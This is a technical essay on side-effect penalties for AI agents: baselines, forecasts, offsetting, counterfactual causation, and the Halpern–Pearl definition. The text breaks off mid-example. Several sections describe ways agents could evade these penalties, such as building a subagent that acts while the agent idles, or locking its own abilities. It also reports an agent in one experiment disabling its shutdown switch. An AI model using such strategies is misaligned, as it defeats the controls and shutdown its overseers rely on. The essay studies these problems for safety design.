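Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. The baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. Their penalty uses the attainable utility measure to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing carries no penalty.

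In the belt test, the agent may incur a penalty when it removes the vase, in the same step that earns the reward. If it then stands still, it incurs no penalty for the rest of the run. If it puts the vase back, that action is compared with leaving the vase where it is, so the agent may incur a second penalty and can't undo the first. In Turner and colleagues' version of the test, the agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back, but the agent with a stepwise baseline did not. The stepwise agents didn't interfere in the sushi restaurant either.

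Each baseline also implies a view of how the world becomes well ordered. Turner and colleagues read the stepwise baseline as assuming that other processes, including people, keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. On this reading, the agent should respect the arrangement it finds at each moment, even where its own actions helped shape it.

Recent designs still compare one action at a time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for an agent, placing a penalty on impact below obedience, a working off switch and truthfulness, but above the task. The penalty compares what the agent believes about the world before and after its action, and the imaginary "nothing" action leaves the world unchanged. That suits the one-round game in which Nayebi first defines the penalty. In a restaurant, however, the customer eats while the robot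 stands idle. A comparison with the previous moment would penalize the robot for the meal, so the robot would again have an incentive to interfere.

### Effects that arrive later

The simplest stepwise penalty misses any damage that takes time to happen. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high building. Just after the drop, the vase is intact in the air, and without the drop it would be intact in the agent's hand. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing for one step would not have saved it, so the agent receives little or no penalty for destroying it.

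The standard remedy is the inaction rollout, a forecast of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer runs one forecast from the actual state and another from the stepwise baseline, and penalizes the agent for the difference. If the agent drops a vase, the first forecast ends with the vase broken on the pavement and the second with it still in the agent's hand.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment. If V(k) is the value of the forecast state k steps ahead, the value of the whole forecast is

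(1 − γ) × (V(0) + γ V(1) + γ² V(2) + …)

Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards, and let γ be 0.9. The forecast value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase alone. The agent is penalized for this loss of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. In general, the penalty for a break k steps away is γ^k times the penalty for an immediate one.

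Forecasts can greatly change the result. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down permanently unless it disables a switch within its first two steps. If it does so at the first step, the one-step comparison misses most of the effect, because an agent that did nothing could still disable the switch at the second. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, the penalty is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. The agent without forecasts disabled the switch, while the agent with nine-step forecasts left it alone.

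### The open door and the red light

Forecasts charge the agent for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion. They don't give it a reason to stop the effect afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, use the example of an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the front door to leave, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. Counting the broken vase as 1 and ignoring discounting, the charges are:

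| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline with forecasts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 1, because the forecast contains a broken vase | 0, because the vase is still intact |
| Then walks on, and the wind breaks the vase | 0, because the vase was going to break by then | 1 for each step after the vase breaks |
| Or closes the door behind it | 0 if truncated, 1 if absolute | 0 |

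With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for the vase whether or not the vase breaks. Closing the door takes time and does not reduce that penalty. If the penalty uses an absolute difference, it also penalizes closing the door, because doing so changes what was about to happen. With the inaction baseline, the agent avoids the whole penalty by closing the door.

The same structure is more alarming when the agent drives a car. The agent starts at point A and earns a reward for reaching point B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the route. We count hitting the pedestrian as 1 and ignore smaller effects.

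1. The agent accelerates. In the forecast the car rolls through the light and hits the pedestrian, while in the forecast from a standstill nobody gets hurt. The agent pays 1.
2. If the agent now does nothing, the car hits the pedestrian. Its action and the default are the same, so it pays 0.
3. If it brakes instead, it prevents the collision. A truncated penalty charges 0 and an absolute one charges 1.
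4. After braking, it waits for the pedestrian to cross and accelerates again. Nobody is in danger, so it pays 0.

Running the light incurs a total penalty of 1, while stopping incurs a penalty of 1 or 2 and makes the car arrive later. Changing the penalty's weight β doesn't help. If arriving is worth 10, the agent runs the light when β is below 10 and never leaves point A when β is above 10.

When the car does hit the pedestrian, the total penalty is correct, because the agent is penalized exactly once for a harm it caused. But if the agent brakes and prevents the harm, the penalty for accelerating remains. With a signed difference, braking would cancel that penalty of 1, but the restaurant robot would also be rewarded for taking a dish that the customer was about to eat. To reward only the first kind of prevention, the designer would need to know which of the impending changes the agent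 had itself set in motion, which is what the baseline was supposed to show.

Lindner and colleagues find another fault in the forecasts, which assume the agent does nothing after a single action. In such a forecast, an agent can jump but can't prepare to land. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead. An agent that was going to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But once the door is open, the agent incurs no truncated stepwise penalty for walking on, so an agent that reconsidered its plan at that point would leave the door open.

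### A road where doing nothing means a crash

Stepwise comparison also fails when the default is a disaster at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that crashes if the agent stops steering at any point, so the baseline is always a wreck. While it keeps steering, the agent could spill coffee over the seats, scratch the paint and break the radio without penalty, because none of this damage counts as a loss compared with a wreck.

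According to a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post about how agents might get around such penalties, a stepwise baseline with forecasts can repeatedly penalize the agent for turning the wheel to stay on the road, because the car would crash if the agent did nothing. An inaction baseline that starts with the car parked includes no crash, so it doesn't penalize the agent for avoiding one.

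Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for this case, such as following the road. They add that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task. Following the road doesn't apply to a kitchen robot, for example, so the designer would have to supply a new default for each job.

### Rewarding the finished state

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in their first paper but the inaction baseline in 2020, after recognizing a trade-off. The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo its own effects, so the agent will close the door but may also put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive, which protects the vase but leaves the door open. The two cases differ because opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, while saving the vase is the purpose of the task.

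Krakovna and colleagues propose allowing all offsetting and using the task reward to protect the result. The agent earns its reward at every step in which the task remains done, not just once on completion. With the earlier numbers, the agent is penalized 0.5 a step while the vase is intact. If it also earns 1 a step, it gains 0.5 a step by leaving the vase alone and nothing after breaking it. They think it is fair to ask this of the designer, who has to specify what the agent should do anyway, whereas the list of things to avoid is endless.

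The two proposed rewards for the belt are one for states in which the vase is intact and one for states in which it is off the belt. Both work in the grid example. But a robot with hands could satisfy the second by taking the vase off the belt and smashing it on the floor. It would keep receiving the reward while bringing the world closer to a baseline in which the vase is broken. The designer therefore has to reward what people actually want from the task, which is hard because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, most tasks have too many consequences to list.

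Lindner and colleagues raise three further objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

Another fix is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent collects a reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for rescuing the vase, the comparison begins with the vase off the belt, so putting it back counts as damage. On the way to the store, the agent hasn't collected a reward yet, so the baseline hasn't restarted and the agent still gains by closing the door. This handles both examples, but it works only where rewards are rare. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes stepwise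 again. The designer also has to add a forecast at each restart, or the comparison will leave out damage that is already on its way.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting. The agent would not be allowed to interfere with anything downstream of its goal, such as the survival of the rescued vase, but could undo its other effects, such as the open door. This works only if someone has drawn the model correctly and the task has a definite goal. They leave tasks without a definite goal as an open problem.

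### Paying to restrict oneself

Critics also argue that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, meaning that an agent would accept a loss now to limit its own later choices. Suppose the penalty depends on how soon a robot could press a red button, and this ability is valued at 0.9 to the power of the number of steps the robot would need. The robot has no reason to press the button. Its route to work starts eight steps from the button, passes within three steps of it, and ends eight steps away again. With absolute differences and a weight of 1, the robot incurs a penalty of about 0.30 as it approaches the button and another 0.30 as it moves away.

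Now suppose the robot can first disable its own ability to press the button for the next 20 steps. The value falls from 0.43 to 0.12, which incurs a single penalty of 0.31. The rest of the walk adds no penalty, because the lock now determines how soon the robot could press the button, wherever it stands. Disabling the ability halves the robot's total penalty, even though it was never going to press the button.

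The criticism is sound, but the robot's incentive to lock its own hand comes from measuring what it could do if it tried, not from the stepwise baseline. An inaction baseline penalizes the robot whenever it is closer to the button than it was at the start, and a suitable lock would remove that penalty too. A penalty based only on facts about the world, such as whether the vase is intact, doesn't change when the robot locks its own hand.

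### Handing the work to a subagent

An agent can avoid more of the penalty by having something else act for it. In the post on stepwise inaction, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that builds a subagent, a second agent that pursues the same task reward, and then does nothing for the rest of the run. In a deterministic world, the actual state then matches the stepwise baseline at every step, so the penalty is zero. The subagent can do whatever earns the most reward, as long as the first agent remains able to do nothing. For example, a restaurant robot could build a second robot, then stand idle and incur no penalty while the second robot broke every egg in the kitchen.

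That leaves only the act of building the subagent to penalize, and a clever agent might avoid that penalty too. Suppose again that the agent is eight steps from the red button. It programs the subagent to stay still for two turns and then act freely, unless the agent has set off for the button, in which case the subagent keeps out of the agent's way. When the subagent starts up, the agent could still reach the button in eight steps, so the measure hasn't changed and a one-step comparison produces no penalty.

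Forecasts close part of this gap. According to one reply to Armstrong, a forecast made just after the agent builds a subagent includes whatever the subagent will do while the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for those effects before they happen. This works only if the effects affect the goals the designer has chosen to measure. The reply's suggested fix is to add a goal that every state satisfies except the one before the subagent existed.

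Armstrong answered in the post's comments that this requires a general way of identifying subagents, which he suspects is impossible. He added that the penalty for building a subagent must be larger than the penalty for doing the job directly, and that a subagent with fine control over the measured goals might keep the penalty for building it very low. The other side replied that the designer needs to recognize only the starting state, but conceded that an agent could still benefit from building a subagent. Doing so in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. On the winding road, the agent would then avoid the repeated penalties for steering.

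The original inaction baseline resists this better, because nothing the agent does can change it. If the penalty compares facts about the world, Armstrong finds that a subagent makes no difference, because the eggs are intact in the baseline and the penalty applies whether the agent or the subagent broke them. If the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, the agent can still use a subagent to avoid it. In Armstrong's example, the agent is penalized for gaining the power to teleport, but not when its subagent gains that power.

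Nayebi requires each subagent to inherit its maker's five goals. The proposal treats creating a subagent as an explicit command with the new program attached. That may suit software that starts copies of itself through a known channel, but it is less clear how it would apply to a robot that assembles a helper from spare parts. Checking the result afterwards also has limits, because Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

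### When the comparison starts

Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt at step three and walks away at step four, and the vase breaks at step six. In a causal model with a separate variable for each action, replacing the action at step three with "nothing" saves the vase, but replacing only the action at step four doesn't. The agent's part in the breakage therefore depends on when the comparison starts, even though the events are the same.

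If the default starts before the agent acts, all the agent's actions are counted, but the good it has done is also treated as a departure from the default. A later start avoids penalizing the agent's finished work, but it also exempts any damage the agent has already set in motion. A stepwise agent moves the start forward every time it acts, so its penalty is measured against a default that includes its own past actions. It can exploit this by waiting, or by building something that acts while it waits.

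When an agent works for months, somebody has to choose when to reset the baseline. Suppose a coding agent schedules a script on Monday evening to delete old files overnight, and its operator resets the baseline every morning. If Monday's assessment doesn't include a forecast of the script's effects, the deletion isn't counted against the agent on either day.

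## Telling the agent's effect from chance

The proof that an inaction baseline removes the interference incentive holds only in a deterministic world. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the effect of chance with an agent that stays in one spot in a room. A person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

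The filter on future tasks counts a task that needs the vase only if the vase survives both in the actual world and in an imagined one where the agent does nothing. Suppose each world gets its own random draws, with no discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase has a 0.9 chance of surviving in each world, so it survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent guards the vase, it always survives in the actual world, and the probability rises to 1 × 0.9 = 0.90. The agent therefore gains 0.09 by keeping the person away.

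The 0.09 comes from runs in which the person knocks the vase over in the actual world but not in the imagined one. An idle agent does the same thing in both, so the formula penalizes it for a chance difference in what the person does.

The gap disappears if both worlds use the same random numbers. A simulator generates these from a starting number called a seed, and two runs with the same seed get the same numbers. The person then knocks the vase over in both worlds or in neither, so doing nothing scores 0.90, the same as guarding. Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining their definition so that an interference incentive exists if the default is not the best policy for a given seed. Real events can't be rerun under identical conditions, and they see no clear way to apply this refinement outside simulation.

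Comparing average outcomes can miss damage the agent causes. The vase survives 90% of the time both by default and with an idle agent, so a penalty based on averages would be zero for an idle agent. It would also be zero for an agent that guards the vase against the person but carelessly breaks it 10% of the time, since the vase still survives 90% of the time. With matched draws, this agent would be penalized in 9% of runs, the ones where it broke a vase that would otherwise have survived.

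Matching can also be partial. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) treats the link between two worlds as a matter of degree, from fully independent to fully synchronized. In one of its examples, a patient has a 90% chance of surviving in either world and an 89% chance of surviving in both, because the patient's underlying health carries over but other kinds of luck do not. If the vase's two fates were linked in the same way, doing nothing would score 0.89 and guarding 0.90. The gain from interfering would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, and only a perfect match would eliminate it.

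### An average effect and a single loss

A trial can show how much an agent changes the rate at which vases break, but not whether the agent caused the loss of a particular vase. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, calls these two problems "effects of causes" and "causes of effects". Predicting what an intervention will do requires only the probabilities of the outcomes under each choice. But Dawid thinks some form of counterfactual logic is unavoidable when assigning responsibility for a past event, as a court must.

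Suppose 10 out of 100 vases break when an agent is present, and 10 out of 100 break when it is absent. The agent may have no effect on any vase, or it may break ten and save ten others that people would have broken. Its average effect is zero in both cases, but in the second it caused every loss that occurred.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study a quantity that applies to the single case. The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome which followed an action would not have occurred without it:

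PN = P(no loss if the agent had not acted, given that the agent acted and a loss occurred)

The difficulty is that nobody ever observes the same vase on the same afternoon both with and without the agent. Suppose a randomized trial gives a loss rate of p with the agent and q without it. Tian and Pearl prove that

max(0, p − q)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

and that nobody can narrow these bounds without a further assumption. If p is 30% and q is 20%, the lower bound is 0.1/0.3, or one third, and the upper bound is 1. Two imaginary groups of 100 kitchens show why the range is so wide:

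| What happens to the vase | The agent never prevents a loss | The agent prevents as many as it can |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks with or without the agent | 20 | 0 |
| Breaks only with the agent | 10 | 30 |
| Breaks only without the agent | 0 | 20 |
| Never breaks | 70 | 50 |
| Total losses with the agent | 30 | 30 |
| Total losses without the agent | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of necessity | 1/3 | 1 |

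A trial gives the same result in both groups. For each loss that the agent prevents, it must cause one more, so if it prevents k losses, the probability of necessity is (10 + k)/30. A larger trial would estimate the 30% and the 20% more precisely but would give no information about k. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the same point about lawsuits over the side effects of drugs, where even the best possible data on effects give only an interval for this probability.

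If we assume that the agent never saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, the answer is at the lower end. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It may be reasonable for a toxic chemical, but it is doubtful for a capable agent, which can steady a wobbling vase or shut a window before the wind gets in. A lower loss rate with the agent than without it in a trial would refute the assumption, because the agent must have prevented something, but a higher loss rate wouldn't confirm it.

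Courts have often used a rule based on the lower bound, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk p/q. If the relative risk is above 2, causation is more likely than not. With rates of 30% and 20%, the relative risk is only 1.5, but this doesn't rule out the agent as the probable cause. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision, points out that the probability of causation can exceed one half even when the relative risk is below 2.

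Randomization also matters. Suppose managers send robots to the busiest kitchens, where 30% of vases would have broken anyway, and keep them out of quieter kitchens, where 20% break. The recorded rates are again 30% with robots and 20% without, but the robots made no difference on average, and the lower bound falls to 0. Even a randomized trial isn't enough if the loss in question happened in a kitchen that a manager chose. Tian and Pearl show that trial results alone then place no limit on the probability of necessity, and that loss rates from ordinary use are needed too.

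### What an agent would do at each end of the range

Suppose a trainer gives the agent a penalty for each loss equal to the estimated probability of necessity. The following calculation, which is not Tian and Pearl's, shows the agent's incentives if the trainer uses one end of the range as the estimate.

At the lower bound, the agent's average charge is p × (p − q)/p = p − q, or zero if that is negative. An idle agent has p equal to q and is charged nothing, so it has no reason to interfere. But an agent whose work raises the loss rate from 20% to 30% can bring its charge back to zero by preventing an equal number of accidents that people would have caused. Cutting off the total difference at zero has the same fault, which let the restaurant robot offset a broken egg by taking a customer's dish.

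At the upper bound, the average penalty is p, as long as p and q add up to no more than 1. This penalizes the agent for every loss that happens while it is present, including losses it didn't cause, and the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing any of them. A trainer who chooses the upper bound out of caution recreates the starting-state penalty.

The true value would avoid both faults, because it counts the vases the agent broke without subtracting the ones it saved. But we can't get it from the trial alone, and assuming "no prevention" to get it would be especially unwise here, because the resulting charge rewards some agents for preventing losses.

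### Losses the agent only brought forward

Even a correct probability of necessity can miss some of what an agent did. Suppose a robot breaks a vase at noon that a person would otherwise have broken at three. If the trainer checks only at closing time, the robot's action wasn't necessary for the loss, even though the robot broke the vase, because it would have been broken by then anyway.

*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes the distinction between excess and etiologic cases of disease drawn by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins. In an excess case, the disease would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure helped cause the disease, which would not have occurred when it did without the exposure. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but an etiologic case isn't an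 excess case if something else would have caused the disease before the study ended. The excess and etiologic fractions are the shares of all cases that meet each definition.

The vase therefore counts as an excess case if the trainer checks at two o'clock, when the person would not yet have broken it, but not if the trainer checks at closing time. In the kitchens where the agent never prevents a loss, 20 vases break by closing time with or without it. If the agent broke all 20 before anything else could, the excess fraction is 10/30 and the etiologic fraction is 30/30. If it broke none of them, both fractions are 10/30. So assuming no prevention fixes the probability of necessity at one third, but the etiologic fraction can still be anywhere from one third to 1.

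*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins, in which one twin from each pair is exposed to a hazard. In one pair, the exposed twin dies during the study and the unexposed twin dies later, but before the study ends. Both twins in the other pair survive. By the end, half of each group has died, so the risks are equal, although the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group. The usual formulas therefore tend to underestimate the etiologic fraction, and *Causal models in epidemiology* notes that the size of the error is unknown. For example, we can't tell how many workers with asthma would have developed it later without a workplace allergen. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to infer the probability of causation in one person directly from a comparison of rates.

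An agent penalized only for excess losses can be careless with any vase that somebody else will break before closing time. A penalty that compares the worlds with and without the agent at every step is better here, because it also covers the three hours in which people could have used the vase. That comparison still requires knowing when the other person would have broken the vase.

### Working out what would have happened in a long run

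The same problem arises many times over in a sequential decision problem, where an agent takes a series of actions. The usual way to ask what a different action would have led to is to treat the next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and some hidden noise. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each step of the recorded run, work out which values of the noise could have produced the state that actually followed.
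2. Replace the agent's actions with the ones of interest, such as doing nothing.
3. Run the model again from the start with the inferred noise.

This method is a form of matched randomness that uses an estimate of the random noise instead of a shared seed. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version called the Gumbel-max model. The model gives each possible next state a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score comes next. To estimate the noise, one can draw many sets of these random numbers and discard those that would not have produced the observed state.

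But the recorded run becomes less informative as the imagined one departs from it. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, if no state could have followed both the recorded step and the imagined one, the Gumbel-max model returns the original probabilities. From there on, the imagined run gets fresh draws, as in the calculation that gave 0.81. They therefore consider only imagined runs that stay close enough to the record for it to remain informative. This restriction suits a doctor reviewing a patient's treatment, but a default of doing nothing for a month may lead far from anything the agent recorded.

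The counterfactual probability also depends on which model is chosen. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example with three states and one action. From state 0, the next state is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it is 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose the system moved from state 0 to state 1. The Gumbel-max model gives a probability of 0.65 that it would have moved to state 2 if it had been in state 1 instead, but models that fit the same data equally well give anything from 0 to 1.

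Models that fit the same data can disagree about a different past because each value of the noise amounts to a complete list of where every state would lead. With three states and one action there are 27 such lists, and a model assigns a probability to each. From data we can estimate how often state 0 leads to state 1 and how often state 1 leads to state 2, but not how often both entries appear on the same list, which is what the question about a different past depends on.

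Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions. Under counterfactual stability, the outcome changes to another one only if the change of state or action makes that other outcome more likely relative to the one observed. Under counterfactual monotonicity, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the imagined world, and failing to see a possible outcome can't make it more likely. Together, the two assumptions reduce the range in the example to a single value, 0.6. They help less on larger problems, where the average width of the range fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on a fairly predictable grid and from 0.65 to 0.55 on a noisier one.

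These ranges assume that the transition probabilities are known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for error in estimating them. In their example, one model suggests that a different dose could have prevented a sepsis patient's bad outcome, but another model consistent with the data may imply that the patient would have done badly at any dose. Their method looks for the fewest changes of action that would have led to a better result under every model that fits the data.

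A trainer could apply the same standard to an agent and penalize it only for losses that would have disappeared under every such model. That would rarely penalize the agent for someone else's accident, but in a noisy world it would leave much of the damage the agent did cause unpenalized.

### Models in which chance is real

All these methods treat chance as ignorance of some hidden fact, so anyone who knew the noise fully could work out what would have happened. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) drops this assumption and allows the same causes to have more than one result, so changing an action can lead to more than one imagined world. A variable keeps its actual value in an imagined world if all its causes keep theirs. Otherwise, its value is drawn again from the original probabilities.

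Beckers defends this approach further in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), arguing that even some simple nondeterministic models can't be turned into deterministic ones without adding unrealistic variables.

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) show that if a nondeterministic model leaves out no hidden factors, the probability of necessity equals the probability of no loss without the agent. If the vase is lost 30% of the time with the agent and 20% of the time without it, the probability of necessity is 0.8, because the imagined world without the agent is a fresh draw in which the vase survives 80% of the time. If there may be hidden factors and nothing else is known about them, the probability of necessity again lies between one third and 1.

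Nondeterministic models also allow assumptions that deterministic models can't, such as that no hidden factor makes the outcome nearly certain. If the chance of a loss always lies between 10% and 90%, both with and without the agent, the formula in Watson and Beckers narrows the range in the example to between 0.60 and 0.87. The assumption would fail for a vase in a locked cupboard, because the vase would be almost certain to survive.

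Oddly, the value of 0.8 doesn't depend on the loss rate with the agent. In the earlier example, a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the agent is fetching a cup from the same room, the vase breaks 10% of the time whether the agent fetches the cup or stands still. If the model contains only the agent's action and the vase, the probability of necessity is 0.9. The agent then receives an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for accidents it didn't cause, and it can avoid the penalty by guarding the vase. An idle agent receives no penalty, because its actual behaviour is the default, so the outcome under the default is the same as the actual outcome.

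Adding a variable for the person's action solves this. If the agent doesn't affect whether the person knocks the vase, the knock carries over into the imagined world and the vase breaks there too, so the probability of necessity is 0. The designer then needs only a record of what the person did and good reason to think that the agent didn't influence it, rather than the seed of the real world. But if the person stumbled because the agent was in the way, or hurried because it was coming, the knock has to be drawn again at random in the imagined world, and the problem returns.

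*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that causal statements lose their predictive power when actual outcomes are kept in this way. It argues that anyone who used such counterfactuals to make policy would wrongly conclude that tossing a coin is a good way to settle future relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg. This is less of a problem for a penalty, which concerns a loss that has already happened. The agent still has to predict its penalties when it chooses an action, but it can use ordinary probabilities for that.

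### Running a language model again

Fresh draws are easy to get from a language model. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it has just computed. After it has answered one prompt, we can ask what it would have answered to another.

To work out what a language model would have answered to a different prompt, some researchers use the Gumbel-max model, saving the random numbers behind the first answer and reusing them for the second. This requires control over how the language model picks its tokens, which most commercial providers don't give outsiders. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that one can instead run the language model again on the other prompt. Each token depends on everything before it, including the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the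 causes of every token and nothing carries over from the first answer.

The computer's random numbers are not truly random, and in principle one could recover them. Beckers thinks doing so would answer the wrong question. If the program takes its seed from the clock, the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" would depend on whether we also imagined asking on Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

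Suppose a coding agent deletes a file after reading a prompt that contains a careless instruction. Without that instruction, it deletes the file in 20 of 100 reruns. On Beckers's account, the probability that the instruction was necessary for the deletion is about 0.8. Anyone can estimate this probability if they have access to the model and can restore the files and everything else the agent had read. The estimate covers only the instruction's part in what the agent did, because measuring the agent's part in what happened to the user's work would also require rerunning the user's behavior.

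Beckers also shows how to add counterfactual stability without a deterministic model, by ruling out some outcomes before making the fresh draw. In one example, the output is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, whatever the prompt. If the prompt changes, the plain rule draws a new number, but the stable rule keeps the old one. For the agent fetching a cup, the stable rule gives the right answer even if the model has no variable for the person. The chance of a loss is the same either way, so the broken vase stays broken in the imagined world and the agent receives no penalty.

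The stable rule works less well when the agent raises the risk even slightly. If 20% of vases break without the agent and 20.1% break with it, the rule allows a fresh draw after every loss. The probability of necessity then jumps from 0 to 0.8, which raises the agent's average charge from 0 to about 0.16. The agent could avoid this charge by preventing just enough of other people's accidents to bring the rate back to 20%.

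Beckers suggests also using nondeterministic models for sequential decision problems when the probabilities reflect real chance. Rerunning is not enough there, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. An imagined run can therefore rejoin the recorded one, and from then on the recorded outcomes apply to it too. Such problems also often involve hidden factors, and Beckers leaves open which outcomes the rule should exclude in that case.

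## Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause

Comparing the world with and without the agent can give the wrong answer even when chance plays no part. A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. If an agent and a person knock a vase at the same moment, and either knock alone would have broken it, neither knock is a but-for cause, even though the vase would be intact if both had kept still.

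Under the but-for test, an action causes a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. This is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits, and Halpern traces the idea back to the philosopher David Hume in 1748. A penalty with an inaction baseline applies the same test to everything the agent did, by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the agent and a person smash a vase together, and the person's blow alone would have broken it, the agent receives no penalty for the vase.

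The same gap appears in measures designed for robots and vehicles. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores each moving agent by how much its motion, compared with a default move, reduces the moves open to another agent. In one case, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third agent between them. The third has no feasible move left, but the other two each score zero, because either one alone would still have caused a collision. The paper leaves such cases to measures of group responsibility.

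### Overdetermination and preemption

The two simultaneous knocks are a case of overdetermination: each event is sufficient for the outcome, and both operate.

In preemption, one sufficient cause brings about the outcome before a backup can. Sometimes the backup never starts, which philosophers call early preemption. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots and kills the victim, so the supervisor does nothing. In a household version, a person wants a shelf clear by noon and will sweep a vase off it if the robot hasn't. The robot does so at eleven, so the person never acts.

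In late preemption, both processes are under way and one finishes first. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Similarly, a robot and a person might both swing at a vase, and the robot's arm hits it half a second sooner.

Intuitively, the robot alone is to blame for the swept shelf and for the first blow. The but-for test identifies no cause in either case, because the vase would have broken without the robot. The test works when the outcome needs both contributions. If a vase is so heavy that toppling it takes two pushes, removing either push saves it, so each push is a but-for cause.

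### The Halpern–Pearl definition

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, even if the outcome would have happened without it. The most influential definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They keep the but-for question, which is whether the outcome would have happened without the event, but allow it to be asked under changed circumstances. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. The fire would have started without the lightning, but not if the arsonist had also stayed at home.

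The difficulty is deciding which changes to allow, since imagining enough of them could turn almost anything into a cause. In the 2005 version, the event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given causal model if it meets these conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2(a): The model's variables divide into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. For some other value of X and some setting of the variables in W, the outcome does not happen.
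- AC2(b): With X back at its actual value, the outcome happens again. It must do so even if only some of the variables in W take the new setting, and even if any of the variables in Z return to the values they actually had.
- AC3: X = x contains nothing superfluous. X may stand for several events together, but no smaller selection of them meets the other conditions.

Roughly, Z is the path from the cause to the outcome, and W is everything else. AC3 prevents "dropped a match and sneezed" from being a cause of the fire.

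Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes the case that led to the 2005 revision of the definition. A prisoner dies if a guard fires a gun that a colleague has loaded, or if a second guard loads and fires his own. The colleague loads the first guard's gun, but the first guard doesn't fire. The second guard loads and fires his, and the prisoner dies. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun was a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if the first guard had fired and the second had not. The 2005 version also requires that the prisoner would still have died if the only change were that the second guard didn't fire. He would have lived, so loading the unused gun is not a cause under that version.

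In the forest fire, suppose W contains the match, and the match is set to "not dropped". There is then a fire only if there is lightning, which satisfies both AC2(a) (no fire without lightning) and AC2(b) (fire with lightning). The lightning is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the match.

The rock throwers need a more detailed model. With variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the equation is the same as for the fire, and both throws are causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and another for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact:

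- Suzy hits = 1 if Suzy throws.
- Billy hits = 1 if Billy throws and Suzy hits = 0.
- The bottle shatters if Suzy hits = 1 or Billy hits = 1.

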